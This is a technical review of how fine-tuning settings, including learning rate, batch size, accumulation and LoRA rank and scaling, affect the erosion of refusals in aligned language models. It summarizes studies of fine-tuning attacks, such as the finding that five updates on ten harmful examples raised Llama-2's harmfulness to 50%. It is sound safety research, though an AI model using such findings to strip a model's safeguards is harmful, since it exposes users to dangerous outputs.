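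Some scripts set warm-up as a fixed number of steps, which can be longer than a short run. If linear warm-up is set to 500 steps and the dataset allows only 115, the learning rate never gets past 23% of its peak. The whole run can then move the weights only about as far as 13 steps at the peak rate would, and a safety test would probably find little damage whatever the data contained.

A checkpoint from the middle of a run also differs from the final checkpoint of a shorter run. In the linear-decay example, the learning rates over the first 500 of the 1,000 steps sum to 0.036. In a run planned for 500 steps, with the same peak and proportions, they sum to 0.025. A report of harm "after two epochs" could refer to either kind of checkpoint.

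### Batch size, gradient accumulation and epochs

Gradient accumulation imitates a large batch on a GPU with little memory. The computer works through several small batches in turn, averages their gradients without changing the weights, and then makes one update. The number of updates is

$$\text{updates} = \text{epochs}\times\frac{\text{examples}}{\text{batch per GPU}\times\text{GPUs}\times\text{accumulation}}$$

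With 8 examples per GPU, two GPUs and no gradient accumulation, each update uses 16 examples, so one epoch on Dolly's 14,624 examples takes 914 updates. Accumulating gradients over 20 batches raises the examples per update to 320 and cuts the epoch to 46 updates. If nothing else changes, the limit on how far the weights can move falls twentyfold.

A larger batch also makes each gradient less noisy, which partly offsets this loss. Suppose a weight's gradient averages $\mu$ over the examples and varies from one example to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$. With a batch of $B$ examples, Adam's average step is about

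$$\eta\,\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2/B}}$$

When noise dominates, this is close to $\eta\mu\sqrt{B}/\sigma$, so a batch four times as large moves the weight twice as far per step in the consistent direction. With the number of epochs fixed, there are a quarter as many steps, so the weight moves half as far in total. Doubling the learning rate restores the original distance, which is why a common rule for Adam scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. When the gradients agree, a larger batch can't lengthen the steps, and the total distance falls to a quarter. A sweep over batch sizes at a fixed learning rate and number of epochs therefore changes the amount of training as well as the noise.

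When datasets of different sizes are trained on for the same number of epochs, their limits differ in proportion to the number of steps. Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with machine-written answers, has about 50,000 examples after filtering. At 16 examples per update and a constant learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the limit for one epoch is about 0.062 on Alpaca and 0.018 on Dolly. Researchers can equalize the number of steps by cutting the larger dataset, as Fraser and colleagues did, or by repeating the smaller one, which makes the model more likely to memorize it. Cutting is usually better when the question is whether one kind of content is more harmful than another.

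### The claim that harmless data erodes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started the dispute with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on benign public datasets. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that received a 5.

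| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Qi and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning might damage safety because the model forgets its safety training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. For Llama-2 they used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They also tried a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, and found that higher rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, so they already treated these settings as part of the cause. GPT-3.5 Turbo users could choose only the number of epochs, which left a developer who saw this damage with little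 to tune.

The same paper also shows that the direction in which the data push the weights can matter far more than the distance the weights can move. Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 50.0% after five updates on ten explicitly harmful examples, which could move a weight by at most about 0.00025 at the learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. The epoch on Dolly took about 115 updates and could move a weight nine times as far, yet it raised the rate to only 12.1%.

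### The safety basin

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how a model's refusals change as its weights move away from their starting point. They drew a random direction, scaled it in every layer to the size of that layer's weights, and added a fraction of it to the model. A fraction of 0.1 adds noise a tenth as large as the weights. They measured attack success rate (ASR) on 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained certain keywords.

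In all four models that Peng and colleagues tested (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), ASR stayed near its original level for small weight changes and then jumped sharply. They call the region of unchanged safety a safety basin. Accuracy on knowledge questions instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually around them. Keyword matching could mistake gibberish for compliance, but they report that the models still wrote fluently when ASR was high.

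They then fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples for five epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. Random directions can't show the path of this training, because it moves the weights within a very small set of directions, and a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to all of them. They instead plotted the checkpoints along the line from the original weights to the final ones, and found that each epoch moved the model further out until it left the basin.

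The basin picture is useful but limited. The plotted line ends at a model that training has made unsafe, so ASR has to rise somewhere along it, but the width of the basin in random directions doesn't predict where. Peng and colleagues also trained Llama-2 for ten epochs on the 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. At the same batch size, this run makes four times as many updates as the harmful-only run, but its ASR stayed at about 0.2%. It had more updates in which it could have left the basin, so it stayed because of the direction the examples pushed the weights.

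Peng and colleagues also average the safety margin over random directions into a score, VISAGE, and propose using it to measure a model's risk before fine-tuning. Llama-2 scores 85 and Vicuna 73. After training on ten harmful examples, their ASRs were 85.2% and 89.2%, and after 100 examples, 95.4% and 96.7%. As predicted, the model with the higher score had the lower ASR in both cases, but two models with differences this small are weak evidence that VISAGE measures risk.

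### Whether better settings prevent the damage

Kwak and colleagues argue that poor optimization, rather than an unavoidable conflict between usefulness and safety, causes much of the harm that Qi and colleagues found. They suggest that small batches and high learning rates push a model out of its safety basin. They ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B, and further tests on Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-3B.

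On Dolly, they varied the settings one at a time and extended some runs to make up for slower learning:

| Setting | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 16, 64, 256 | 16, 32 |
| Learning rate | $1\times10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$, $5\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-7}$, $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| Accumulation | 1, 5, 10, 20 | 1, 5, 10, 20 |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation generally gave lower ASR at similar utility. Utility was measured with MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following graded by a language model. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, ASR stayed high regardless of run length, but at $2\times10^{-5}$ it fell from 15.56% to 8.56%.

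The main comparison is between plain fine-tuning at the default settings and the best-tuned run. On Dolly, ASR fell from 15.96% (83 harmful replies out of 520) to 4.62% (24 out of 520), and GPT-4o's average harm rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 1.59 to 1.34. On Alpaca, ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%. On a third dataset, ten examples designed to make a model more obedient, ASR fell from 45.77% to zero, while the utility score stayed at 3.03.

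Kwak and colleagues also tested other ways to stabilize training. L2 regularization penalizes large weight changes. Uniform rehearsal mixes stored safety examples into the training data. A-GEM adjusts any update that would raise the loss on safety examples. Their own method keeps a running average of the weights during training.

| Method | Dolly utility | Dolly ASR | Alpaca utility | Alpaca ASR |
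|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.46 | 15.96% | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Best-tuned settings | 4.89 | 4.62% | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| L2 regularization | 3.81 | 14.42% | 4.13 | 18.46% |
| Uniform rehearsal | 4.30 | 4.81% | 4.97 | 9.81% |
| A-GEM | 3.81 | 0.58% | 4.16 | 2.31% |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70% | 5.38 | 3.08% |

The direct L2 penalty on weight changes hardly helped, which is some evidence against an explanation based on distance, but the penalty may have been too weak.

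The weight-averaging result is hard to interpret for another reason. The published formula is

$$\bar\theta_t = \rho\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\theta_t$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average and $\rho$ is the share that the old average keeps. The best result used $\rho=0.25$. At that value the original model's share is 25% after one step and about one millionth after ten, so the average trails the trained weights by only a third of a step. So small a lag could hardly remove more than four fifths of the harm. The code may do something else, such as pulling the weights back towards the original model at every step, in which case the method mainly limits distance. The dependence on $\rho$ is at least consistent with that: ASR was 10.19% at $\rho=0.01$ and zero at 0.4, where utility also dropped to 3.29.

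### Testing the claim on other benchmarks

AdvBench requests are blunt, and tuning helped much less with subtler ones. Kwak and colleagues report these percentages for Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last two.

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Best-tuned settings | LoRA | Gradient clipping | A-GEM | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
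| AdvBench | 15.96 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 9.62 | 0.58 | 2.50 |
| SafetyInstruct | 8.6 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 5.66 | 6.37 | 5.66 | 6.32 | 7.55 | 3.07 |
| WildJailbreak | 57.50 | 48.85 | 44.40 | 50.00 | 43.90 | 37.25 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 80.48 | 74.76 | 73.33 | 73.33 | 67.62 | 80.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 32.58 | 37.22 | 42.78 | 37.26 | 34.41 | 49.35 |

Tuning cut ASR by 71% on AdvBench but by only 15% on WildJailbreak, from 57.50% to 48.85%. WildJailbreak's prompts disguise harmful requests. The tuned model did slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests whether a model continues text in a toxic way. Its score on harmless but complicated prompts also fell by almost six points, so part of the safety gain may come from the model becoming less helpful in general.

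LoRA matched or beat the best-tuned run on every safety test. Gradient clipping had a smaller effect on AdvBench, as expected under Adam.

Tuning also lowered ASR on AdvBench for the other models, from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi. Unlike with Llama-2, it reduced their toxic continuations too. These are large improvements, but both rates stayed well above 5%. Even Llama-2's ASR didn't return to its level before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues measured 0.19% for the original model on the same 520 requests, also judging replies by keywords, which is one harmful reply compared with 24 after the best-tuned run. Kwak and colleagues' tables have no WildJailbreak score for the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from them how much of the 57.50% is due to fine-tuning.

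Kwak and colleagues use MT-Bench to argue that a lower learning rate doesn't mean less learning, but the original model already does well on MT-Bench, so a run that barely changed it would keep both its utility score and its refusals. In Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.92 after training on all of Alpaca and 3.36 after all of Dolly. Loss on unseen Dolly examples would better show whether the tuned model learned Dolly.

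The extra epochs don't settle the matter either. Five epochs at a batch size of 256 come to 290 updates, under a third of the 914 in one epoch at a batch size of 16. Kwak and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate by 0.85 at regular intervals. If they did so once per epoch, as is usual, ten epochs allow only 5.4 times as much movement as one, and no number of epochs allows more than 6.7 times as much. A run at a tenth of the learning rate can therefore never move as far as one epoch at the full rate allows. At $2\times10^{-8}$, the lowest rate tried on Llama-3.2-1B, a weight can move by at most about 0.00002 in the first epoch.

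The accumulation sweep on that model looks more informative. Its runs lasted 1, 5, 10 and 20 epochs. If they accumulated gradients over 1, 5, 10 and 20 batches respectively, every run made about 914 updates, and the runs differed mainly in gradient noise. ASR still fell with more accumulation, which supports the idea that gradient noise causes some of the damage.

Kwak and colleagues report neither their best settings nor a separate set of harmful requests for choosing them. If they picked the run with the lowest ASR on the same 520 requests used for the reported results, the figure is too optimistic. Suppose 20 settings all have a true ASR of 10%. With 520 requests, chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the lowest of the 20 will on average be near 7.5%. Differences between seeds would widen the gap, and the tables don't include the spread over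 seeds. This kind of selection could explain part of the 11-point fall on Dolly, though probably not all of it. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers tuned one arm and left the other at its defaults.

Those defaults differ from the settings behind the original claim. Kwak and colleagues attribute their learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batch size of 8 to Qi and colleagues, who in fact used a batch size of 128 for harmless data. Because Kwak and colleagues trained on two GPUs, each update used 16 examples, so an epoch had about eight times as many updates as in the original experiment. Their sweep shows that a small-batch baseline can be much improved, but it can't show that small batches caused the original damage, which appeared at a batch size of 128.

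The choice of dataset also had a larger effect than tuning. Kwak and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on samples of ORCA, a Microsoft instruction dataset, matched in size to Dolly and Alpaca. ASR was 0.0% and 0.19% with the ORCA samples, against 15.96% with Dolly and 18.46% with Alpaca. They found that ORCA was slightly more similar to a safety dataset than Dolly or Alpaca, but considered the similarity too low to explain the result. Because the sizes match, different numbers of steps can't explain it either, as long as the other settings were the same.

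### Random noise and trained changes

Kwak and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights to test whether safety is more fragile than usefulness. At a noise standard deviation of 0.004, the model had stopped refusing, while its utility was falling only slowly. They also found that fine-tuned models further from their starting weights tended to have a higher ASR, and that averaging the fine-tuned and original weights equally brought ASR below 3% with little loss of utility.

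The mixing test is stronger evidence that distance matters, because it shortens the path that training took. The noise test measures how much random change the weights can take before the model stops refusing, but fine-tuning doesn't change weights at random. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, five updates on harmful examples moved each weight by at most a sixteenth of 0.004, and the model then gave fully harmful answers to half of the requests. The noise threshold is therefore not a safe distance for fine-tuning.

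### Damaging examples and higher learning rates

Guan and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 benign examples that are unusually damaging to safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's harmfulness was 3.71 after training on such examples from Dolly, compared with 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 1.18 before any fine-tuning. Both sets had 100 examples, so their content accounts for most of the difference.

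With the damaging examples, harm rose with the learning rate and levelled off above $5\times10^{-5}$. Guan and colleagues suggest a lower rate as a simple protection, which agrees with Kwak and colleagues. The effect of batch size was less regular, and of the sizes 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, those between 10 and 20 did the most harm. If these runs lasted five epochs, the default in that paper, they made between 250 updates at batch size 2 and 15 at batch size 40, so the run with the most updates wasn't the most harmful. Heavy training on so few examples may have damaged the model's ability to give any detailed answer, harmful or not. Qi and colleagues offered the same explanation when more epochs on Alpaca failed to raise the harmfulness rate. But when Guan and colleagues trained for one epoch on 2,000 Dolly examples, a few of them damaging, smaller batches clearly did more harm. Larger batches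 may therefore be safer only for some datasets and run lengths.

A lower learning rate can also reduce accuracy on the fine-tuning task, which a general utility score can miss. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on seven tasks, including maths, medical questions, programming and translation, and compared learning rates of $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$. The higher rate damaged safety more in all three models and on most tasks, but it also gave higher accuracy on most tasks. A developer who tunes for the task will therefore tend to choose the higher rate without noticing the damage to safety. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work, which found ordinary users unlikely to produce harmful models by accident, may have underestimated the risk because it used low learning rates and models with strong initial safety.

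Initial safety mattered as well. Before fine-tuning, Mistral already complied with 65.5% of the requests in one safety test, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3 and 9.5% for Qwen. Mistral became substantially less safe even at the lower learning rate. Some of the measured harm could be judge error, because three of the seven tasks are multiple choice and the judge was a version of Llama Guard, which labelled many single-letter replies as unsafe in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

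The two learning rates in *DataRx* differ by a factor of ten, and nothing suggests that the slower runs got extra steps, so their lower accuracy may only mean that they stopped too early. Kwak and colleagues did extend some of their slower runs, but they didn't measure how well the models had learned the new data. To test whether a lower learning rate itself reduces harm, researchers would need to train at several rates until each run reached the same accuracy on unseen task examples, and then compare the harm. If the slower runs were safer, developers could avoid much of the damage by lowering the learning rate, but if they were equally harmful, the damage would come with learning the task.

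## LoRA and full fine-tuning

Many safety studies train only with LoRA, which needs far less memory than full fine-tuning. LoRA can look much safer in comparisons of the two methods, as it did in the tests by Kwak and colleagues. But at the same learning rate, LoRA usually trains a model less than full fine-tuning does, and how much less depends on LoRA-specific settings. A low harm score after LoRA can therefore result from too little training, as it can after a run with a tiny learning rate.

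### How an adapter changes the weights

A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices. The small correction that LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains for such a matrix $W_0$ is the product of two narrow matrices, which together form an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, $B$ is 4,096 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 4,096, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 16 the adapter has 131,072 trainable parameters, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. The scale $s$ stays fixed during training.

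$A$ starts with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the gradients of the two factors are

$$\nabla_B = s\,G A^\top \qquad \nabla_A = s\,B^\top G$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the gradient of $A$ is zero and only $B$ moves on the first step. Adam cancels the size of the gradient, including the factor $s$, so it moves each entry of $B$ by the full learning rate $\eta$. The first change in $W$ is $s\,\Delta B\,A$, which is proportional to $s\eta$. Plain gradient descent keeps the $s$ in the gradient, so the change in $W$ would be proportional to $s^2\eta$.

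### Rank, alpha and the two scaling rules

Researchers usually choose a rank $r$ and a hyperparameter $\alpha$, and the software computes the scaling factor $s = \alpha/r$. *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) proposed the rank-stabilized version, $s = \alpha/\sqrt{r}$.

The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each made from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. On the first Adam step, every piece lowers the loss by about the same amount, so the total drop is proportional to $s\,r\,\eta$. With $s=\alpha/r$, this equals $\alpha\eta$ at any rank. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by an AI company that sells a LoRA training service, reports that early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was causing their code to ignore the rank. With the rank-stabilized rule, $s=\alpha/\sqrt{r}$,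 the first drop grows with the square root of the rank. Under plain gradient descent, the drop is proportional to $s^2 r\,\eta$, so the rank-stabilized rule is the one that makes it independent of rank.

The table compares three adapters on a single matrix at the same learning rate. The last two columns are multiples of the values in the top row.

| Adapter | $s$ | Length of the first change in $W$ | First fall in the loss |
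|---|---|---|---|
| $r=32$, $\alpha=64$, standard | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| $r=32$, $\alpha=64$, rank-stabilized | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| $r=1$, $\alpha=256$, either version | 256 | 23 | 4 |

A paper that reports $r=32$, $\alpha=64$ and a learning rate, but not the scaling rule, could describe either of two runs whose first steps differ almost sixfold in size. The rank-1 adapter changes the matrix most, but only along one random direction, so the loss falls less than you would expect from the size of the change.

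Rao and colleagues used both of these combinations of rank and $\alpha$, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ at rank 1 and $1\times10^{-5}$ at rank 32. The difference in rates doubles the figures in the bottom row to 45 and 8. But the rank-1 run had a single adapter, while the rank-32 run had one on every target matrix, so the figures don't show which run trained the model more. A difference in behaviour between the runs could come from their different ranks, scales, learning rates or numbers of adapters.

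Kalajdzievski tested the two rules by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples with AdamW, at ranks from 4 to 2,048 and a constant learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. With the standard rule, the loss was about the same at every rank. With the rank-stabilized rule, higher ranks did better. Higher ranks may be able to learn more, or they may have taken longer steps, because under Adam the new rule makes the first change at rank 2,048 about 23 times as effective as at rank 4. In a further test, rank-4 LoRA couldn't match the high-rank results at any learning rate, so small adapters do have a limit. That test doesn't show whether a high-rank adapter with the standard rule would have caught up at a higher learning rate. If harm rises with rank in a safety experiment that uses rank-stabilized scaling, the same two explanations are possible.

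### Where alpha and the learning rate part ways

Doubling $\alpha$ and doubling the learning rate have the same effect on the first step, but not on later ones. After the first step both factors move, and the change in $W$ has three terms, a split that *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) also uses:

$$\Delta W = s\,(\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,\Delta A)$$

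Suppose all gradients keep the same sign for $t$ steps. Each entry of $B$ reaches about $\eta t$, and an entry of $A$ that started at $a$ reaches $a+\eta t$. One piece of the adapter then changes a weight by about

$$s\,\eta t\,(a+\eta t) = s\,\eta t\,a + s\,\eta^2t^2$$

The first term depends on $s$ and $\eta$ only through their product, but the second grows with $\eta^2$. The second term becomes larger than the first once $A$ has moved further than its starting size. In the PEFT library, the entries of $A$ start at up to $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns in $W_0$. For 4,096 columns that is 0.016, and the entries can move that far in about 780 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, or 78 steps at $2\times10^{-4}$. Suppose one run uses $s=2$ with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, and another uses $s=20$ with $2\times10^{-5}$. Their first steps are identical, but after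 1,000 steps the limit on how far one piece can move a weight is about 0.086 in the first run and 0.014 in the second.

Thinking Machines expresses the same point through two quantities that determine how an adapter learns. The product of $\alpha$, the starting size of $A$ and the learning rate of $B$ sets the initial slope of the learning curve. The starting size of $A$ divided by $A$'s learning rate sets how many steps it takes to transform $A$. Raising $\alpha$ tenfold and cutting both learning rates tenfold keeps the initial slope the same but makes $A$ change ten times more slowly.

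Researchers disagree on whether the difference matters in practice. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that, in sweeps on Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion weights, raising $\alpha$ at a fixed learning rate reached a lower loss than raising the learning rate at a fixed $\alpha$. The paper attributes this to the term $\Delta B\,\Delta A$, which grows with the square of the learning rate and need not lower the loss. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the best $\alpha$ was at least 256 at the learning rates typical of full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that at rank 256, an $\alpha$ of 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate tested. But Thinking Machines used $\alpha=32$ throughout and found no value that worked better.

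### Weight decay, dropout and target modules

Weight decay, which in full fine-tuning pulls every weight towards zero, acts only on $A$ and $B$ in LoRA. Each step multiplies both by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting, so their product shrinks by that factor twice:

$$W_0 + s\,BA \;\longrightarrow\; W_0 + (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,s\,BA$$

If an adapter stopped receiving gradients, weight decay would eventually return the model to $W_0$. When $W_0$ is a safety-trained model, weight decay in a LoRA run is therefore a weak defence against losing its safety training.

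At common settings, weight decay has a negligible effect on a LoRA adapter. With $\lambda=0.01$ and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, 1,000 steps of decay shrink an existing adapter by 0.4%, compared with a third at $\lambda=1$. In full fine-tuning at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, $\lambda=1$ would shrink every original weight by 2% over the same number of steps, including the weights that support refusals. Two arms with the same $\lambda$ are therefore not matched if one uses LoRA and the other uses full fine-tuning.

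In an experiment with several stages, the effect of weight decay depends on what happens to the adapter between stages. If a researcher trains a model to misbehave and then repairs it by training the same adapter further, weight decay pulls the model towards the original safe weights. If the researcher merges the adapter into $W_0$ before the repair and starts a new one, weight decay pulls towards the misbehaving model.

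At each training step, LoRA dropout sets a random share of the adapter's inputs, often 5%, to zero and scales up the rest. The original matrix still receives the full input. Dropout makes the adapter's gradients noisier, so Adam moves the adapter less in the directions that the examples share. Dropout is off after training.

Target modules are the matrices that get adapters. A language model's layers contain attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. The original LoRA paper adapted only attention matrices, and many later papers did the same. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on programming examples, attention-only adapters did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices or on all the matrices. Thinking Machines found that the number of trainable weights doesn't explain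 the gap. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters at rank 256 did worse than feed-forward adapters at rank 128, though they had similar numbers of trainable weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). An attention-only run may therefore do little harm because it learns slowly, whatever its dataset contains.

### The evidence that LoRA learns less and forgets less

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths, using either continued pre-training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or instruction fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs for up to 16 epochs. They swept the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. For LoRA, they put adapters on all layers, set $\alpha=2r$, and tried ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured learning with GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and science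 knowledge. The table shows each method's best learning scores, but its general-ability scores come from checkpoints late in training.

| Training data | Task score, full | Task score, LoRA | General ability, full | General ability, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pre-training | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.545 | 0.617 |
| Code, instructions | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pre-training | 0.293 | 0.203 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
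| Maths, instructions | 0.642 | 0.634 | 0.559 | 0.567 |

LoRA scores are for rank 256 unless marked otherwise. At lower ranks, LoRA learned noticeably less from the code instructions, scoring 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64 after four epochs. It forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code, but barely less on maths.

Biderman and colleagues point out that a model that changes less will forget less, so the useful comparison is between models that learned equally well. On the code instructions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning's accuracy and forgot less. On the maths instructions, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. LoRA also preserved general ability much better than full fine-tuning with weight decay. But their decay settings were tiny, and decay in full fine-tuning pulls the weights towards zero, so the test provides little evidence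 about methods that hold a model near its starting weights.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared models that had reached the same accuracy with each method. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on six classification tasks, and LoRA forgot less of the original training on every one. To look for a cause, they split the weight matrices into patterns of different strengths, as Muon does with gradients. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the existing patterns slightly, while LoRA added strong new ones, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the originals.

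In a learning-rate sweep on one task, models with more intruder dimensions forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Adapters with $\alpha=8$ reached the same task accuracy as those with $\alpha=2r$ but forgot much more. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on maths, the researchers tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by reducing the strongest one in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Task accuracy fell by 0.1%, and the forgetting caused by fine-tuning fell by a third. Weakening original patterns of similar strength made forgetting worse.

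LoRA's advantage also disappeared over several rounds of training. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter and starting a new one each time, performance on the earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Even if LoRA preserves an earlier behaviour through one round of fine-tuning, it may therefore not preserve it through several.

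### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on public instruction and reasoning datasets, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They swept the learning rate for every condition and measured loss rather than test scores. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank LoRA followed the same curve until the adapter ran out of capacity, then fell behind.

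LoRA matched full fine-tuning when adapters were on all layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and had enough trainable weights for the information in the data. As a rough guide, a network can store about two bits per weight, and memorizing a dataset takes at most about one bit per token. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B have about 3 million weights, so they could store about 6 million bits. A dataset of 6,000 examples with answers averaging 200 tokens would need at most about 1.2 million. The two-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so real adapters will learn less, but most safety datasets are too small for capacity to be the main limit when every matrix has an adapter. A single rank-1 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only 8,192 weights, far too few to memorize thousands of answers, so it can learn only something simple that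 they have in common.

The learning rate matters more often. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines has no full explanation for this. A simple theoretical argument predicts that the ratio grows with model size, but the measured ratio didn't. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, the best ratio may be nearer 15, because $A$ contributes little until $B$ has grown. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* attributes LoRA's need for high learning rates to low values of $\alpha$, since the best rate fell as $\alpha$ rose.

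According to Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA. A safety comparison that uses $2\times10^{-5}$ for both methods would probably undertrain the LoRA arm. The *DataRx* experiments illustrate this risk, because the LoRA rate that did less damage to safety is a typical rate for full fine-tuning.

Large batches can also make LoRA learn more slowly than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that the gap in loss between the two grew with batch size, and that a higher rank didn't help. A safety study that uses a large batch to protect refusals could therefore slow learning more in its LoRA arm than in its full fine-tuning arm.

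Two models with equal loss on new data may have forgotten different amounts. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, swept the learning rate and measured both learning and forgetting in GPT-2-small trained on maths, instructions and code, and in Llama-2-7B trained on maths. They also plotted the two measures against each other for checkpoints saved during each run. In the GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Full fine-tuning also had the better trade-off on Llama-2-7B.

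Liu and colleagues explain that Biderman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they compared each method only at the learning rate where it learned best. When Liu and colleagues made the same comparison, they also found that LoRA learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate. Liu and colleagues' result is based on picking the best checkpoints from many runs after the fact, which a developer with one run can't do. Their only test on a larger model used maths, where Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning had the better trade-off.

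The optimizer also matters for this comparison. Liu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had the best trade-off when it used the same optimizer as pre-training. A full fine-tuning baseline that uses Muon on a model pre-trained with AdamW could therefore make LoRA look better than it is.

### Variants of LoRA once the learning rate is tuned

Researchers have proposed many modified versions of LoRA and reported large gains over the original. *LoFT* (Tastan et al.), for example, claims that its method consistently outperforms standard LoRA-style methods. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

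They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, including LoFT, tuning the learning rate for each. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best and worst of the ten methods differed by 0.84% in maths accuracy. On other models and tasks, peak accuracies were usually within 2% of each other. The methods peaked at different learning rates, for example on Gemma-3-1B. PiSSA is a variant that starts the adapter from the strongest patterns in the original matrix instead of from zero.

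| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

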